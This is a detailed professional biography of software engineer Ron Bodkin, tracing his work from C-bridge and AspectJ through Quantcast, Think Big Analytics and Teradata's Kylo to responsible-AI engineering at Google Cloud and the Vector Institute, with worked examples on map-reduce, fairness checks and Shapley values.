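# Ron Bodkin: a professional biography, from Think Big Analytics to the Vector Institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and Theoriq

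## Education and early engineering work, 1991 to 2010

Ron Bodkin is a Canadian software engineer and company founder who moved into responsible AI after about two decades in commercial software. Responsible AI is the practice of building and running AI systems so that they are fair, explainable, safe and accountable. Before he worked in that field, he led the engineers at a company that scored a billion internet users for advertisers. He later worked on fairness and explanation tools at Google Cloud, then held senior engineering posts at two institutes in Toronto. Since 2022 he has run a company that builds AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal.

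### From McGill to C-bridge

Bodkin earned an honours BSc in mathematics and computer science from McGill University in 1991 and a master's in computer science from MIT in 1992, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's notice *Ron Bodkin appointed Schwartz Reisman Engineering Lead*. At MIT he worked in the Clinical Decision Making Group, which applied AI to medicine. Theoriq, a company he later co-founded, says his interest in AI began in high school, when he read about powerful computers that ran Lisp, the language used in much early AI research.

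Bodkin started a doctorate but did not finish it. According to Sched's conference biography *Ron Bodkin* (2013), he left after presenting his idea for an internet consultancy at MIT's entrepreneurship contest and reaching the finals. Sched calls the contest the 50k award, while Theoriq calls it the $100k contest. The consultancy became C-bridge Internet Solutions of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Bodkin was its co-founder and chief technology officer.

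C-bridge advised companies on how to use the internet and then built the systems for them. Theoriq names Chevron, Seagate and Toyota among C-bridge's clients. The firm also taught its methods to customers, partners and staff through "C-bridge University". In 2000 the university had a learning centre in Boston and was about to open four more, including one in London, according to *C-bridge Expands Course Offerings for C-bridge University*, a company announcement in Linux Today.

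C-bridge went public on 17 December 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom, and its shares rose 150 percent that day. Such gains were common at the time. InternetNews' *A Year To Remember, With Awe* lists the offering along with that of FreeMarkets, whose shares had gained 483 percent a week earlier. C-bridge sold 4 million shares at $16, and they closed the first day at $40.06 and stood at $51.50 early in 2000, according to InternetNews' *internet.com's INTERNET IPO INDEX*. That makes an offering of $64 million, but *Selected 1999 Public Offerings*, a list from C-bridge's law firm, WilmerHale, gives $73.6 million. The difference is 600,000 shares at $16, or 15 percent of the offering. Underwriters can usually sell about that much extra when demand is strong, so both figures are probably right.

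Theoriq claims that C-bridge reached a valuation of over $1 billion, a $100 million run rate (a year's revenue at the current pace) and 750 employees. eWeek's *Wall Street Tug-of-War* (2001) supports the run rate, reporting revenue of $26.2 million for the last quarter of 2000, or about $105 million a year. The valuation is at least plausible, since at $51.50 a share it would require a little over 19 million shares, and the company had just sold 4 million.

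The headcount is less certain. According to Sched, Bodkin led C-bridge to "a staff of 900 service consultants", and the biography in O'Reilly's *Ron Bodkin* also gives 900. When C-bridge laid off 100 people in early 2001, E-Commerce Times reported that the cut was 14 percent of the workforce, which implies a staff of about 710, much closer to 750 than to 900. A peak of 900 is still possible, but only if nearly 200 people had already left.

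By the time of those layoffs, the shares were at $4.25 and the market for internet consulting was collapsing. By mid-2001, C-bridge had $40 million in cash and what eWeek's *Rebuilding C-Bridge* called "a nearly extinct services business". Its chief executive, Joe Bellini, decided to merge with eXcelon, a Massachusetts maker of software for XML, a format programs use to exchange data. He hoped to combine the consultants' knowledge of industries such as financial services with a product eXcelon could sell. The companies announced a "merger of equals" in May, when C-bridge shares were at $3.02, according to InternetNews' *eXcelon, C-bridge Merge*.

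On 19 September 2001 each C-bridge share was converted into 1.2517 eXcelon shares, according to a filing by the investor Insight Capital Partners, reproduced by Law Insider. A week later Insight bought more eXcelon stock at $0.50 a share, which valued an old C-bridge share at about 63 cents. The consulting side kept shrinking. "We're a product company," Bellini told the trade magazine CRN in *eXcelon CEO Joe Bellini Sounds Off*. At the time, the merged firm expected about $14 million of revenue for the last quarter of 2001, little more than half of C-bridge's own revenue a year earlier.

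Progress Software then agreed to buy eXcelon for $3.19 a share, or about $24 million, after a one-for-eight reverse split. Progress Software's *Form 8-K* (2002) gives the terms. The purchase closed on 19 December 2002. Given the merger ratio and the reverse split, an investor who had bought C-bridge shares at $16 in the offering got back about 50 cents for each one, roughly three years later.

Bodkin's biographies mention only the "successful IPO". None of them says when he left, so his share in the later decisions is unclear. The slump also hit the rival firms Scient, Viant, Xpedior and MarchFirst, and it would be hard to blame it on any one firm's technology chief.

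### New Aspects and aspect-oriented programming

Bodkin next led the first implementation projects and training for customers of AspectJ, an extension of the Java programming language that a group at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, had developed. AspectJ supports aspect-oriented programming, which lets programmers write code that many parts of a program need, such as logging or security checks, in one place.

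Suppose an online shop's program calls its database from 200 places, and the shop wants to know which calls are slow. The obvious method is to add a line before each call that notes the time and a line after it that records how long the call took. This works, but it mixes about 400 lines of timing code with the code for orders and invoices. If the shop wants the times in another format, someone has to edit all 200 places again. A programmer who later adds a new call will probably forget to include the timing code.

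With AspectJ the programmer leaves the 200 places alone and writes one aspect:

```
aspect DatabaseTimer {
    pointcut databaseCall():
        call(* java.sql.Statement+.execute*(..));

    Object around(): databaseCall() {
        long start = System.nanoTime();
        try {
            return proceed();
        } finally {
            System.out.println(System.nanoTime() - start);
        }
    }
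}
```

The "pointcut" describes which points in the program to act on, in this case any call that runs a database statement. The block under it is the "advice", the code to run at those points. It notes the time, lets the original call proceed, and prints how long the call took. A program called a weaver finds every matching call and inserts the advice there, so a programmer who adds a 201st call doesn't have to remember to add a timer.

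One drawback is that a programmer who reads one of the 200 places sees no trace of the timing code. Another is that a careless pointcut can match calls its author did not intend it to match. Bodkin seems to have taken such problems seriously. *Enterprise Aspect-Oriented Programming with AspectJ*, a half-day conference tutorial by Bodkin and Lesiecki (2004), has "How real is AOP for the enterprise?" as the first question in its outline, and they set aside part of the session for ways not to use the method.

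By then Bodkin had his own consultancy. It appears as New Aspects of Security in the programme for *Enterprise Aspect-Oriented Programming with AspectJ*, an earlier tutorial he taught with Colyer, a programmer from IBM, and as New Aspects of Software from 2004. The firm trained and advised companies that wrote large business applications in Java. Bodkin also started aTrack, an open project of aspects that other programmers could reuse.

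Access control may be the best case for aspect-oriented programming, because a forgotten access check can let a stranger read someone's medical file, while a forgotten timer only leaves a gap in the statistics. In an invited talk in March 2005, *Application Security Aspects*, Bodkin proposed stating access control as uniform rules, separate from the code they govern, instead of having each programmer add checks by hand. Security specialists could then write the rules while application developers wrote the application.

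His largest project in the field was Glassbox, a fuller version of the database timer. It was an open-source tool for finding out why a running Java application was slow or failing. *A look inside the Glassbox Inspector with AspectJ and JMX* (Bodkin, 2005), the first of two articles for IBM's developer site, combined aspects that collected the measurements with JMX, Java's standard way of showing a running program's statistics to an outside tool. He aimed to keep the overhead low enough for live systems. The second article, which Eclipse announced on its AspectJ mailing list, covered load-time weaving, which inserts the aspects as the program starts. Nobody has to recompile the program, which matters when much of it is other people's code.

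Operators could switch individual Glassbox monitors on and off while the application ran. Bodkin demonstrated this feature at a conference in *Glassbox*, along with measurements of how much the aspects slowed the application. InfoQ reported that another aspect caught errors from crashed monitors before they could bring down the application. Glassbox also linked each database operation to the connection it had used and recorded the details of the user's request, so that operators could see which request was slow and where the time had gone.

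It is hard to tell how widely companies used Glassbox. Bodkin was still answering users as project lead in April 2008. When one user asked the AspectJ mailing list for something lighter, he replied that he would love to learn from cases where the tool had been a poor fit (Bodkin, 2008, *Alternative to glassbox*).

### Hadoop and look-alike models at Quantcast

Bodkin then joined Quantcast, which recorded hundreds of billions of events a month. As vice president of engineering, he led the data science and engineering teams. Quantcast launched in September 2006 and offered website owners a free count of their audience. It used machine learning to infer what kind of people the visitors were, and made money by helping advertisers reach them.

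Bodkin's slides for a conference talk, *Large Scale Mapreduce Data Processing at Quantcast* (2010), are the best account of the work. Quantcast measured 1.2 billion internet users a month and took in about 10 terabytes of new data every day. No single computer could process that much data in a useful time, so the company used Hadoop, open-source software that stores and processes very large datasets across many ordinary computers.

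Hadoop processes data using map-reduce, which Bodkin explained with the example of counting the words on three tiny web pages. Hadoop first splits the data, so that one machine gets the page "the quick brown fox", another "hi fox" and another "home page brown". Each machine then "maps" its page by writing down a pair for every word, such as (quick, 1), (brown, 1) and (fox, 1). The machines can all work at once because none needs data from the others. Next, Hadoop sorts the pairs and sends all those with the same word to the same machine, which "reduces" them by adding up the counts, so the two (fox, 1) pairs become (fox, 2). The same steps can count the words on a billion pages if more machines are used.

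Much of the difficulty lies in the sort between the map and reduce steps, which Bodkin called "the dash in map-reduce". His example leaves out the word "the", probably on purpose. Nearly every English page contains it, so including it would send a huge number of pairs to one machine while the others sat idle. His remedies were to discard such words, store the common values ahead of time, or break the job into stages.

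Rare errors also become routine at large scale. Bodkin put the rate of undetected errors on ordinary disks at one bit in 10¹⁴. A cluster that reads two petabytes (two million gigabytes) a day reads 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, so at that rate about 160 of them come back wrong every day with no warning. Bodkin's rule was therefore that engineers must attach a checksum to everything they store. A checksum is a short number computed from the data that exposes any change.

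Bodkin's biographies repeat a figure of two petabytes a day, which his slides label "analytical throughput". The summary of Bodkin's (2010) *Large Scale Map-Reduce Data Processing at Quantcast*, the recording of the same talk, gives only hundreds of terabytes a day. A chart of the daily average in the slides, which runs to the second quarter of 2010, has a scale that ends at 1,250 terabytes. Most likely, two petabytes was a recent or peak rate, and the average over the preceding year was near one petabyte. Either way, the figure measures data read rather than data arriving. About 10 terabytes came in each day, so the cluster was repeatedly rereading its stored history.

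Quantcast did this with 3,000 processor cores and, by Bodkin's count, eight people to run the machines and write the code for them. Standard Hadoop was too slow for such a small cluster, because its developers had worked on spreading jobs over 10,000 machines before they worked on speed. Quantcast's engineers therefore replaced the part of Hadoop that moves and sorts the data. Bodkin's biographies credit his teams with having "pioneered" the use of Hadoop. In an interview published in *Big Data* in 2013, after he had left, Quantcast more modestly described itself as "an early user", though it confirmed that it had rebuilt the sorter. The company kept using the system after Bodkin left, and one of its managers told theCUBE that it was processing over 20 petabytes a day on about 1,000 machines in 2013.

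Much of this machinery supported look-alike models, which find web users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The advertiser supplies examples of converters, people who have already bought something or signed up. A learning program compares their browsing with everyone else's to find the patterns that distinguish them. The resulting model scores every other user for similarity, and the advertiser pays to reach those with the highest scores. In Bodkin's example, a model built from 10,000 converters scores a billion internet users and identifies the top one percent, or 10 million people, as potential converters.

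Quantcast ran hundreds of these models at once. Its engineers tested each new version against the one in use on a fixed set of data, and deployed whichever performed better. Hadoop did the computationally heavy scoring in the background, and the results were hours old when a separate program, the bid agent, used them to bid for advertising space. The bid agent responded in under 20 milliseconds.

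The slides contain little about fairness or governance, which Bodkin later worked on. The word "privacy" appears once, in a list of about forty "numerous challenges" that also includes procurement and disaster recovery. Bodkin was an engineer speaking to other engineers about throughput, so the slides are weak evidence of what he thought at the time.

No biography gives the year Bodkin joined Quantcast. In November 2010, QCon's *Ron Bodkin, Think Big Analytics and Former Xerox Parc AspectJ Committer* described him as the founder of a new firm, Think Big Analytics, who still "works with Quantcast". By late January 2011, InfoQ's *Ron Bodkin on Big Data and Analytics* (2011) listed his Quantcast vice presidency as a former job, and he was building Hadoop systems for other companies.

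## Think Big Analytics and its sale to Teradata, 2010 to 2017

Bodkin founded Think Big Analytics in August 2010 in Mountain View, California, with Rick Farnell and Katie Bodkin. Hadoop was free to download by then, but few companies employed people who could build anything with it. Ron Bodkin had led a team with those skills at Quantcast, and he thought other companies would pay for them. "I felt it was a great opportunity to start Think Big," he said later in CRN's *Big Data Solution Provider Think Big Analytics Emerges From Stealth Mode*.

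All three had worked at C-bridge, where Farnell was one of the first senior hires. In IdeaMensch's *Rick Farnell*, Farnell recalls that they planned the company on flip charts at the Bodkins' house and meant to repeat C-bridge's business model with Hadoop in place of the internet. Large companies would again hire consultants who understood a new technology before their own staff did. Farnell had just left Sun Microsystems, where he had watched other firms make money by building on free software. He also says that Bodkin had spent four years at Quantcast, which puts Bodkin's arrival there in about 2006.

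### What the firm did for its clients

In InformationWeek's *Teradata Buys Think Big For Big Data Consulting*, Bodkin explained that companies needed Hadoop because they wanted to study how people behaved over a series of events, and "doing a seven-way join was cost prohibitive even in the most sophisticated databases."

A join matches rows in one database table with rows in another. Suppose an online shop stores one row for every click and wants to find visitors who searched for a product, opened its page, read the returns policy and then left. In SQL, the standard database language, a simple query for this joins the table of clicks to itself once for each step after the first. With billions of clicks and seven steps, that takes an enormous amount of computation. Hadoop's sort can instead send all of one visitor's clicks to the same machine, where a short program reads through them in order.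 Bodkin granted that a company could prepare an ordinary database to answer one such question, but complained that it would have to reorganise the data again for the next one.

Think Big sold its services in stages called Imagine, Illuminate and Implement, according to Huffington Post's *Enterprise Approach to Big Data* (2013). Consultants first worked out with the client which data to analyse and what to build. They then trained the client's staff, and finally assembled the software and adapted it to the client's needs. Bodkin expected the original plan to change, and spoke of "seven to ten corrections" along the way. According to Research Live's *Former Quantcast VP gets $3m funding for big data venture*, the firm sold no analytics product of its own and chose among other companies' hardware and software.

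Hadoop was rarely enough by itself. Bodkin told the interviewer Sramana Mitra (2013), in *Thought Leaders in Big Data*, that it was "not well suited for real-time use cases", such as recommending a product while a customer is still on the page. His solution, much like Quantcast's, was to pair Hadoop with a faster system to handle the responses, usually a NoSQL database, which gives up some features of SQL databases so that it can spread a heavy load over many machines.

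Bodkin and Mitra disagreed about whether clients needed custom work. Bodkin argued that packaged applications usually handled a single set of data, while the larger gains came from combining a company's own records with outside sources. "I completely disagree with you," Mitra replied. Bodkin later compared the problem to building a website, where nobody invents their own payment system but the site as a whole has to suit the company. His argument is reasonable, but he also had a commercial interest in making it because he sold custom work.

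One of his examples was a marketing firm that wanted to combine people's online behaviour with their shop purchases, changes of address and credit bureau data. Bodkin described this as an architecture problem and did not discuss in that exchange whether those people would object. When the Huffington Post asked about security in July 2013, he called new capabilities "a force for good and a force for evil", with hackers in mind. Asked about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, he predicted that public opinion would lead governments to regulate.

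### Staff, customers and funding

Bodkin told the Huffington Post that Think Big's biggest difficulty was finding more people and training them in its methods. The firm ran a course, the Think Big Academy, for its own recruits and for the staff of customers and partners. Bodkin said it had produced hundreds of graduates by 2014. The training helped clients run their systems after the consultants left, though it presumably also lost the firm some follow-up work.

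Many of the consultants worked from a centre in Salt Lake City and flew out to clients when necessary. This let Think Big charge less than some competitors without sending the work abroad, according to DBTA's *Teradata Expands its Big Data Push with Think Big Acquisition*. The firm also had sales offices in Mountain View, Boston, Chicago and New York. When IdeaMensch asked Farnell about a failure, he named the firm's early decision to spread its leaders across the country, which he thought was wrong for a fast-growing start-up.

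Consultants also saved code from one project for use in the next. Teradata (2014) lists sets of components for analysing customers' clicks, data from devices, and financial risk and trading. Fortune counted only "a couple" of these "value accelerators" at the time of the sale.

Think Big's customers included large companies. InformationWeek lists Intel, Johnson & Johnson, NASDAQ, NetApp, EMC and Ancestry.com among about 75 customers, and Bodkin also named Facebook. FinSMEs (2013) adds Apple, Wal-Mart, HSBC and Quantcast, his former employer. In mid-2013, Bodkin said the firm had completed more than fifty projects.

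Think Big had done much of this before announcing any outside investment. In February 2013 it raised $3 million in a round led by Daniel Scheinman, a former Cisco executive. The other investors included WI Harper Group and Andrew Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun. CRN described the firm as emerging from "stealth mode", although its founder had been speaking at conferences under its name since 2010.

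### The sale to Teradata

Teradata announced on 3 September 2014 that it had bought Think Big. Teradata sold data warehouses, which are large databases that organize a company's records for analysis. Think Big was its third big-data purchase in six weeks, after Hadapt and Revelytix. Hadapt made software for querying Hadoop data with SQL, and Revelytix made software that kept track of what a Hadoop system contained.

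Reports of Think Big's size differ. InformationWeek reported that it had 75 employees at the time of the sale and planned to pass 100 by the end of the year. Fortune reported "100 experts", and eWeek's *Teradata, on Buying Spree, Picks Up Think Big Analytics* (2014) reported that about 100 workers were joining Teradata. The higher figure is probably the target, or a rounded version of it. Teradata already had about 5,000 consultants.

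Teradata didn't disclose the price, calling it "not material". Its *2014 Annual Report* (2015) gives a combined figure of $69 million for six acquisitions and some other equity investments in 2014. That averages at most $11.5 million per acquisition, but the report has no breakdown, and Think Big may have cost much more or less.

Teradata had reasons to buy a consultancy for free tools that competed with its own product. Its revenue grew only 1 percent in 2014, which the annual report attributes mainly to tight budgets and customers' recent spending on warehouses, and "to a lesser degree" to the movement of some warehouse work to other platforms. Customers were going to try Hadoop anyway. If Teradata's own consultants did the work, the company would earn the fees and have some say in what stayed in the warehouse.

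Teradata also lacked the staff to meet demand. "The pipeline was bigger than we had resources to fill," Chris Twogood, a Teradata vice president, told Fortune. DBTA's report quoted Bodkin as saying, "Even Teradata struggled to deliver in this area." He added that customers wanted to connect the new open-source tools to the warehouses they already had. He therefore publicly defended the sale by arguing that Hadoop would complement Teradata's products, although he was telling InformationWeek at the same time that traditional databases handled behavioural data badly.

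Consulting brought in $817 million in 2014, about 30 percent of Teradata's revenue. InformationWeek incorrectly reported that it was more than half. Services as a whole brought in 55 percent, but much of that was maintenance. Consulting revenue had not grown since 2013, which gave Teradata another reason to look for a kind of consulting that was growing.

Farnell told Fortune that the sale would take the firm abroad faster than it could have managed alone. Bodkin's experience at C-bridge may also have influenced the sale, though he did not say so. In *Ron Bodkin President of Think Big Talks Analytics and Technology Disruption*, an icrunchdata interview from about eleven months after the sale, he recalled that C-bridge had gone "from a hot market to insanely hot to nuclear winter". He said he had misjudged the timing and underestimated how much a company depends on the supply of capital. Selling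 a consultancy while demand was still rising would be consistent with those lessons.

Teradata kept Think Big as a separate brand under Bodkin and its existing management. Twogood promised that it would stay neutral between vendors and that Teradata would not expect it to promote Teradata products. Journalists seem to have had doubts. Fortune's writer remarked on how often the subject came up in her briefing, and a year later, according to ChannelBiz (2015), Teradata was still denying that the unit was just a way to sell its products. Bodkin told icrunchdata that his team remained "independent consultants without bias". That may well have been true, but these assurances all came from people employed by Teradata, and consultants who work for a data warehouse company have an obvious reason not to recommend that clients stop using its warehouses.

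### Expansion abroad

Teradata first added a centre in Mumbai. In April 2015, it announced offices in London and Munich and another centre in Dublin, according to Teradata's *Think Big Expands Big Data Consulting Business into Global Markets* (2015). Farnell moved to London to run the expansion.

In July 2016 Teradata bought Big Data Partnership, a London consultancy that did similar work, and merged it into Think Big. Teradata planned to use its staff in Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, the Nordic countries and China (Teradata, 2016). It again did not disclose the price. Big Data Partnership had started in 2012 and had raised $6.7 million from investors (Mohapatra, *Teradata acquires Big Data Partnership to boost hadoop consulting*). Think Big began offering its services in Japan that November, and it also opened in Malaysia.

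Bodkin told icrunchdata that the biggest change since the sale was the money for research and development. His team was using the money to turn past work into components for data lakes. A data lake stores a company's data in its original form, so people can decide later how to use it, whereas a data warehouse requires them to organise the data first. HGST, a storage drive maker, had been building a data lake with Think Big for over two years and used it to find quality problems in its manufacturing.

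### Kylo

The components became Kylo, which Teradata released as open-source software on 8 March 2017. O'Reilly credits Bodkin with leading its development. Teradata's *An Industry First* (2017) explains why it was needed. A data lake typically took six to twelve months to build, by which time the business might want something else. Engineers were expensive, and other employees often found the finished lake too hard to use.

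The engineers spent much of their time on pipelines, the programs that bring data in from each source. To load a company's daily orders into the lake, for example, someone had to write code that fetched them, rejected impossible dates, put the rest into a consistent format and stored the result, and then do much the same for deliveries and refunds. With Kylo, an engineer prepared a template once, and other staff filled in a form specifying where the data came from and which checks to apply. Kylo then passed the work to existing open-source programs. NiFi moved the data, and Spark, a faster alternative to Hadoop's map-reduce, did the heavier processing. Kylo could also profile the data, which means summarising each column to show, for example, how many values are missing.

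Teradata's best example was a telecommunications company where 30 engineers had spent months writing pipelines by hand. One person using Kylo then imported, cleaned and checked the same data in under a week. Teradata did not name the company, and the comparison probably overstates Kylo's advantage, because the engineers had already had months to find problems in the data.

Kylo drew on more than 150 projects, and Teradata said a dozen multinational companies were testing it or using it in production. Kylo shows how much of Bodkin's custom work had repeated the same tasks. Clients still needed their own combinations of data, as he had told Mitra, but they didn't need a new program for every step.

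### Bodkin's last posts and the end of the brand

By the time Kylo came out, Bodkin had stopped running Think Big and Farnell was its president. According to Sched, Bodkin became Teradata's chief technology officer for architecture and services. He led consulting teams that designed systems combining Hadoop, Spark, public cloud services and data warehouses. He also led a group that worked on AI, blockchain and GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks. According to O'Reilly, he also created an AI incubator at Teradata.

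In June 2017 he appeared in SiliconANGLE's *Teradata’s challenge* (2017) as vice president and general manager for AI. Two years earlier he had called Hadoop "the most exciting technology of them all" and had written a blog post disputing that its market was stalling. Now he said many customers had "bought a little too much of the hype" and had scaled back their plans. They preferred to talk about uses, such as catching fraud or predicting when a machine would need repair.

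He was at least as optimistic about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as he had been about Hadoop. He thought it "quite reasonable to expect" 10,000 times the performance for the same price within five years. Performance would have to double about every four and a half months, while under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

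Bodkin left for Google later in 2017. Teradata was still selling AI consulting under the Think Big Analytics name that October, with Farnell as a spokesman, and the name also appears in a slide deck from Teradata (2018). The name seems to have fallen out of use soon afterwards. Teradata's *80 Percent of Enterprises Investing in AI but Cite Significant Challenges Ahead* (2017) lists Atif Kureishy as a vice president at Think Big Analytics, but insideHPC's *Atif Kureishy, Global VP, Emerging Practices at Teradata* (2019) mentions only Teradata in his title.

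Teradata dropped Kylo in early 2019, and the last official release came out that March. According to a notice by Matt Hutton, which a reader copied in a reply to Baravik in *What happened to the Teradata Kylo product*, Teradata had been the project's only sponsor and the team could not immediately find another. The licence allowed anyone to carry on with the code, and some users wanted to. In *Developers interested in continuing as Apache project?*, Soroka (2020) offered to help move Kylo to the Apache foundation, the home of Hadoop and Spark. Users at the Aerospace Corporation and the Korean firm LG CNS replied with interest, but two months later Soroka wrote that he had heard from none of the original developers and that there could be no project without developers.

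In the same discussion, Zubair Muhammad, who had worked with Kylo for four or five months, said he liked the way it organised pipelines but complained of weak security and trouble running it on large clusters. Ahmad Hassan replied that it could use outside clusters and that he had written his own security plug-in. Hassan's team had nearly finished rebuilding the user interface when Teradata "decided to pull the plug".

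## Responsible AI at Google Cloud, the Vector Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2017 to 2022

Bodkin became technical director for applied AI in the office of the chief technology officer at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other companies. He most likely started in the second half of 2017. His biographies give no start date, but he was still speaking for Teradata in June 2017, and by 9 March 2018 SiliconANGLE had interviewed him as a Google director for *Artificial intelligence technology shows signs of maturing, says Google AI expert* (2018).

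His team helped other companies use AI that Google had first built for its own products, such as software that recognises images or processes text. He told SiliconANGLE that companies had once expected to store all their data and easily get value from it, but they had to "put some effort in curating the data". Teradata's customers had learned much the same lesson with Hadoop.

According to O'Reilly, these customers were among the largest companies in the world. Bodkin was "technical executive sponsor" for some of them, according to his speaker biography for GOTO Copenhagen, a software conference. When it hired him, the Vector Institute (2020) noted that he had also worked with Google's product teams on tools that check whether a model is fair and explain its results. He had worked with AI for years by then, but this is the earliest work on responsible AI that his biographies mention.

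### What a fairness check measures

Organisations define responsible AI with slightly different lists. Marian Croak of Google named fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in a talk summarised by Shared Assessments. The Vector Institute's list also includes governance, security and "value alignment", which means getting a system to act on human values. Engineers can't learn much from these terms until someone turns them into measurements.

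Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from a city and 100 from the countryside, and already knows who repaid. In the city 80 people repaid, and the model would have approved 72 of them, or 90 percent. In the countryside 50 repaid, and it would have approved 30, or 60 percent. Rural borrowers who repaid are four times as likely to be turned down as city borrowers who repaid, 40 percent against 10. The bank could easily miss this because the model's overall accuracy may look good enough. If the model also refuses 16 of the 20 city borrowers who defaulted and 40 of the 50 rural ones, it is right about 158 of the 200 borrowers, or 79 percent.

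The check compares approval rates among people who repaid, but the bank could also compare approval rates among all applicants, which are 76 percent in the city and 40 percent in the countryside. If the bank adjusted the model to approve 45 of the 50 reliable rural borrowers, the first rate would be 90 percent in both places. The second would still be 76 percent in the city and 55 percent in the countryside, assuming the same 10 rural defaulters were approved. The bank could close that gap only by refusing more of the reliable people in the city or lending to more people in the countryside who would default. Someone at the bank has to decide which measure matters, even though software can calculate both.

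### The 2019 talks

Bodkin gave two talks on responsible AI at GOTO Copenhagen in November 2019, one for engineers and one for business leaders. In *Responsible AI for Engineers*, Bodkin (2019) listed bias, adversarial attacks and unintended harms to users and society as the main problems. An adversarial attack alters an input to fool a model, for example by putting a few stickers on a road sign so that a car's software misidentifies it.

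GOTO put recordings of both talks on YouTube, and the chapter titles for *Responsible AI for Engineers* on Class Central indicate some of his examples. "Compass" presumably refers to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict who will reoffend, and "Microsoft Twitter" to Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. Another chapter covers filter bubbles, where a site shows people only what they already like. Bodkin also gave positive examples, including software that detects diabetic eye disease.

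Several chapters are about explaining a model's decisions. One method, Shapley values, divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Say the bank's model gives an average applicant 50 points and another applicant 90, because of her high income and long employment. Her income alone would have raised the score to 70, and her employment alone to 60. Income therefore adds 20 points if counted first and 30 if counted after employment, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. Employment gets 15 by the same method, and together they account for the full 40 points. The applicant can see from this what helped her, but not whether the model was right to use it.

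Bodkin worked through a fairness case study for the engineers, with remedies that included collecting more data and changing the loss function, which measures a model's errors and which training tries to minimize. The bank could count each wrongly refused rural borrower twice. The model would then wrongly refuse fewer of them, but it would probably approve more bad loans. GOTO Copenhagen's *Responsible AI for Engineers* also lists "secondary metrics" as a topic. Engineers use these to watch for harm that the main target doesn't measure.

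The business talk took place on Tuesday 19 November, according to GOTO Copenhagen's *Responsible AI for Business Leaders*. It focused less on methods than on why a company should pay for them. In *Responsible AI for Business Leaders*, Bodkin promised to explain how to "stay ahead of regulation and business risks". Class Central's *Responsible AI for Business Leaders* lists chapters on Google's principles, effective governance and data cards, which are short documents describing where a dataset came from and what it is fit for.

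In both talks Bodkin presented Google as a model. In 2018 the company had published its AI Principles, which listed the aims of its AI work and the uses it would not pursue. Its staff also reviewed new projects, products and customer deals for benefits and risks, according to Google's *Responsible AI*. Google had a commercial reason to care about ethics, because each AI project abandoned over ethical problems was a possible lost sale for a company like Google. Frey (2020), a director at Google Cloud, cited a survey in which over 90 percent of executives had met ethical problems when adopting an AI system, and 40 percent of those had abandoned the project.

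Bodkin's talks are good evidence of which tools he knew and recommended, but weaker evidence that Google's governance worked, because he was describing his employer's rules to possible customers, and Google both wrote the rules and judged whether it had followed them. He gave a more critical account of the company after he left.

### The two Toronto institutes

The Vector Institute is a non-profit AI research organisation that opened in 2017 with money from Ontario, the Canadian government and companies. The Logic's *The Vector Institute at five* called it a "puzzling chimera", because it did research, supplied computing equipment, advised companies and helped them find staff. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, part of the University of Toronto, studies how societies should govern powerful technologies. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, was its director.

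On 26 August 2020, the Vector Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced that they had jointly hired Bodkin, who had spent most of his working life in the United States. He started on 8 September as Vector's vice-president of AI engineering and chief information officer, and as Schwartz Reisman's engineering lead. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Vector Institute appoints new VP of AI engineering* (2020), he said he wanted to lead with AI solutions that "exemplify responsible uses of AI". Hadfield told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that she aimed to connect AI researchers with social scientists and humanists and to turn their work into practical solutions quickly. Bodkin was to help develop those solutions.

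Vector created a new engineering team for him to run. To make much use of its researchers' papers, a bank or hospital needs engineers who can turn them into working software. Vector also relied heavily on funding from the companies that wanted this help. Industry partners paid C$11.1 million of its C$33.8 million revenue in the year to March 2021, more than either government, according to the Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021).

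The team had five areas of work:

- **Industry:** It would support ten applied projects in which sponsors' staff trained advanced models on Vector's computers and learned to do the same at home. One was about dataset shift, which happens when the world changes and a model's training data no longer resembles it, as in the pandemic.
- **Responsible AI:** With Schwartz Reisman, it would build tools for fairness, explanation and governance into the process of putting a model to use.
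- **Health:** It would help hospitals adopt AI while protecting patients' privacy.
- **Research:** It would make Vector's own experiments faster and easier to repeat.
- **Computing infrastructure:** It would buy and run the machines.

Much of this work resembled Think Big's consulting and training, but Bodkin was now doing it for a non-profit and with far more attention to risks.

### What the engineering team delivered

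By autumn 2020, Vector had 240 additional GPUs running, which it had probably ordered before Bodkin arrived. His team kept the computers available while everyone worked from home, and opened them to more researchers, first in a trial and then permanently. The total number of GPUs is unclear, because Vector wrote of "thousands of GPUs" in both 2020 and 2021, but its *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) lists only "1,000+".

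The same report gives 330 percent growth in full-time AI engineering staff for the year to March 2022, but no headcount. Growth from 10 people to 43 would match that rate, and growth from 3 to 13 would come close. The report also gives a figure of more than 5,000 "hours of engagement" with sponsors, hospitals and others.

That number is respectable for a new team but probably smaller than it sounds, because Vector seems to have counted every participant's time separately. One three-day course run by the team had 55 participants from 20 organisations and accounted for over 1,440 hours of engagement, or about 26 hours per participant. If Vector counted the rest in the same way, 5,000 hours is equivalent to about 190 people taking a course of that length.

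The course taught ways to analyse sensitive data without exposing it. One of these, multi-party computation, lets several organisations calculate a joint result while keeping their own data private. For example, three hospitals may want to know how many patients they have in total with a rare disease, but none may reveal its own number. The first has 40 patients, adds a secret random number, say 500, and passes on 540. The second adds its 25 and passes on 565, and the third adds its 35 and returns 600. The first hospital subtracts 500 and announces the total, 100. No hospital learns another's count, provided that no two share their figures. Participants also built a simple working prototype, often for a problem from their own jobs.

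The engineers and Vector's health staff developed CyclOps, a set of tools for hospitals to test and monitor models that predict patients' risks. A model may work well in the hospital where its developers trained it but badly in another, or get worse as patients and treatments change. CyclOps lets a hospital compare a model's performance across places, periods and groups of patients. It was probably the team's clearest contribution to responsible AI. In March 2022 it was still in development, using records from GEMINI, a project that covered 33 hospitals with over 60 percent of Ontario's hospital beds.

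The team also helped the phone company TELUS build a system that learns to cool a data centre efficiently, and then published the models for others to use. The team worked on forecasting wildfires and on cutting the energy use of heating and ventilation systems. Vector credits all this work to teams, and it's hard to separate Bodkin's part from that of colleagues such as Deval Pandya, the director of AI engineering.

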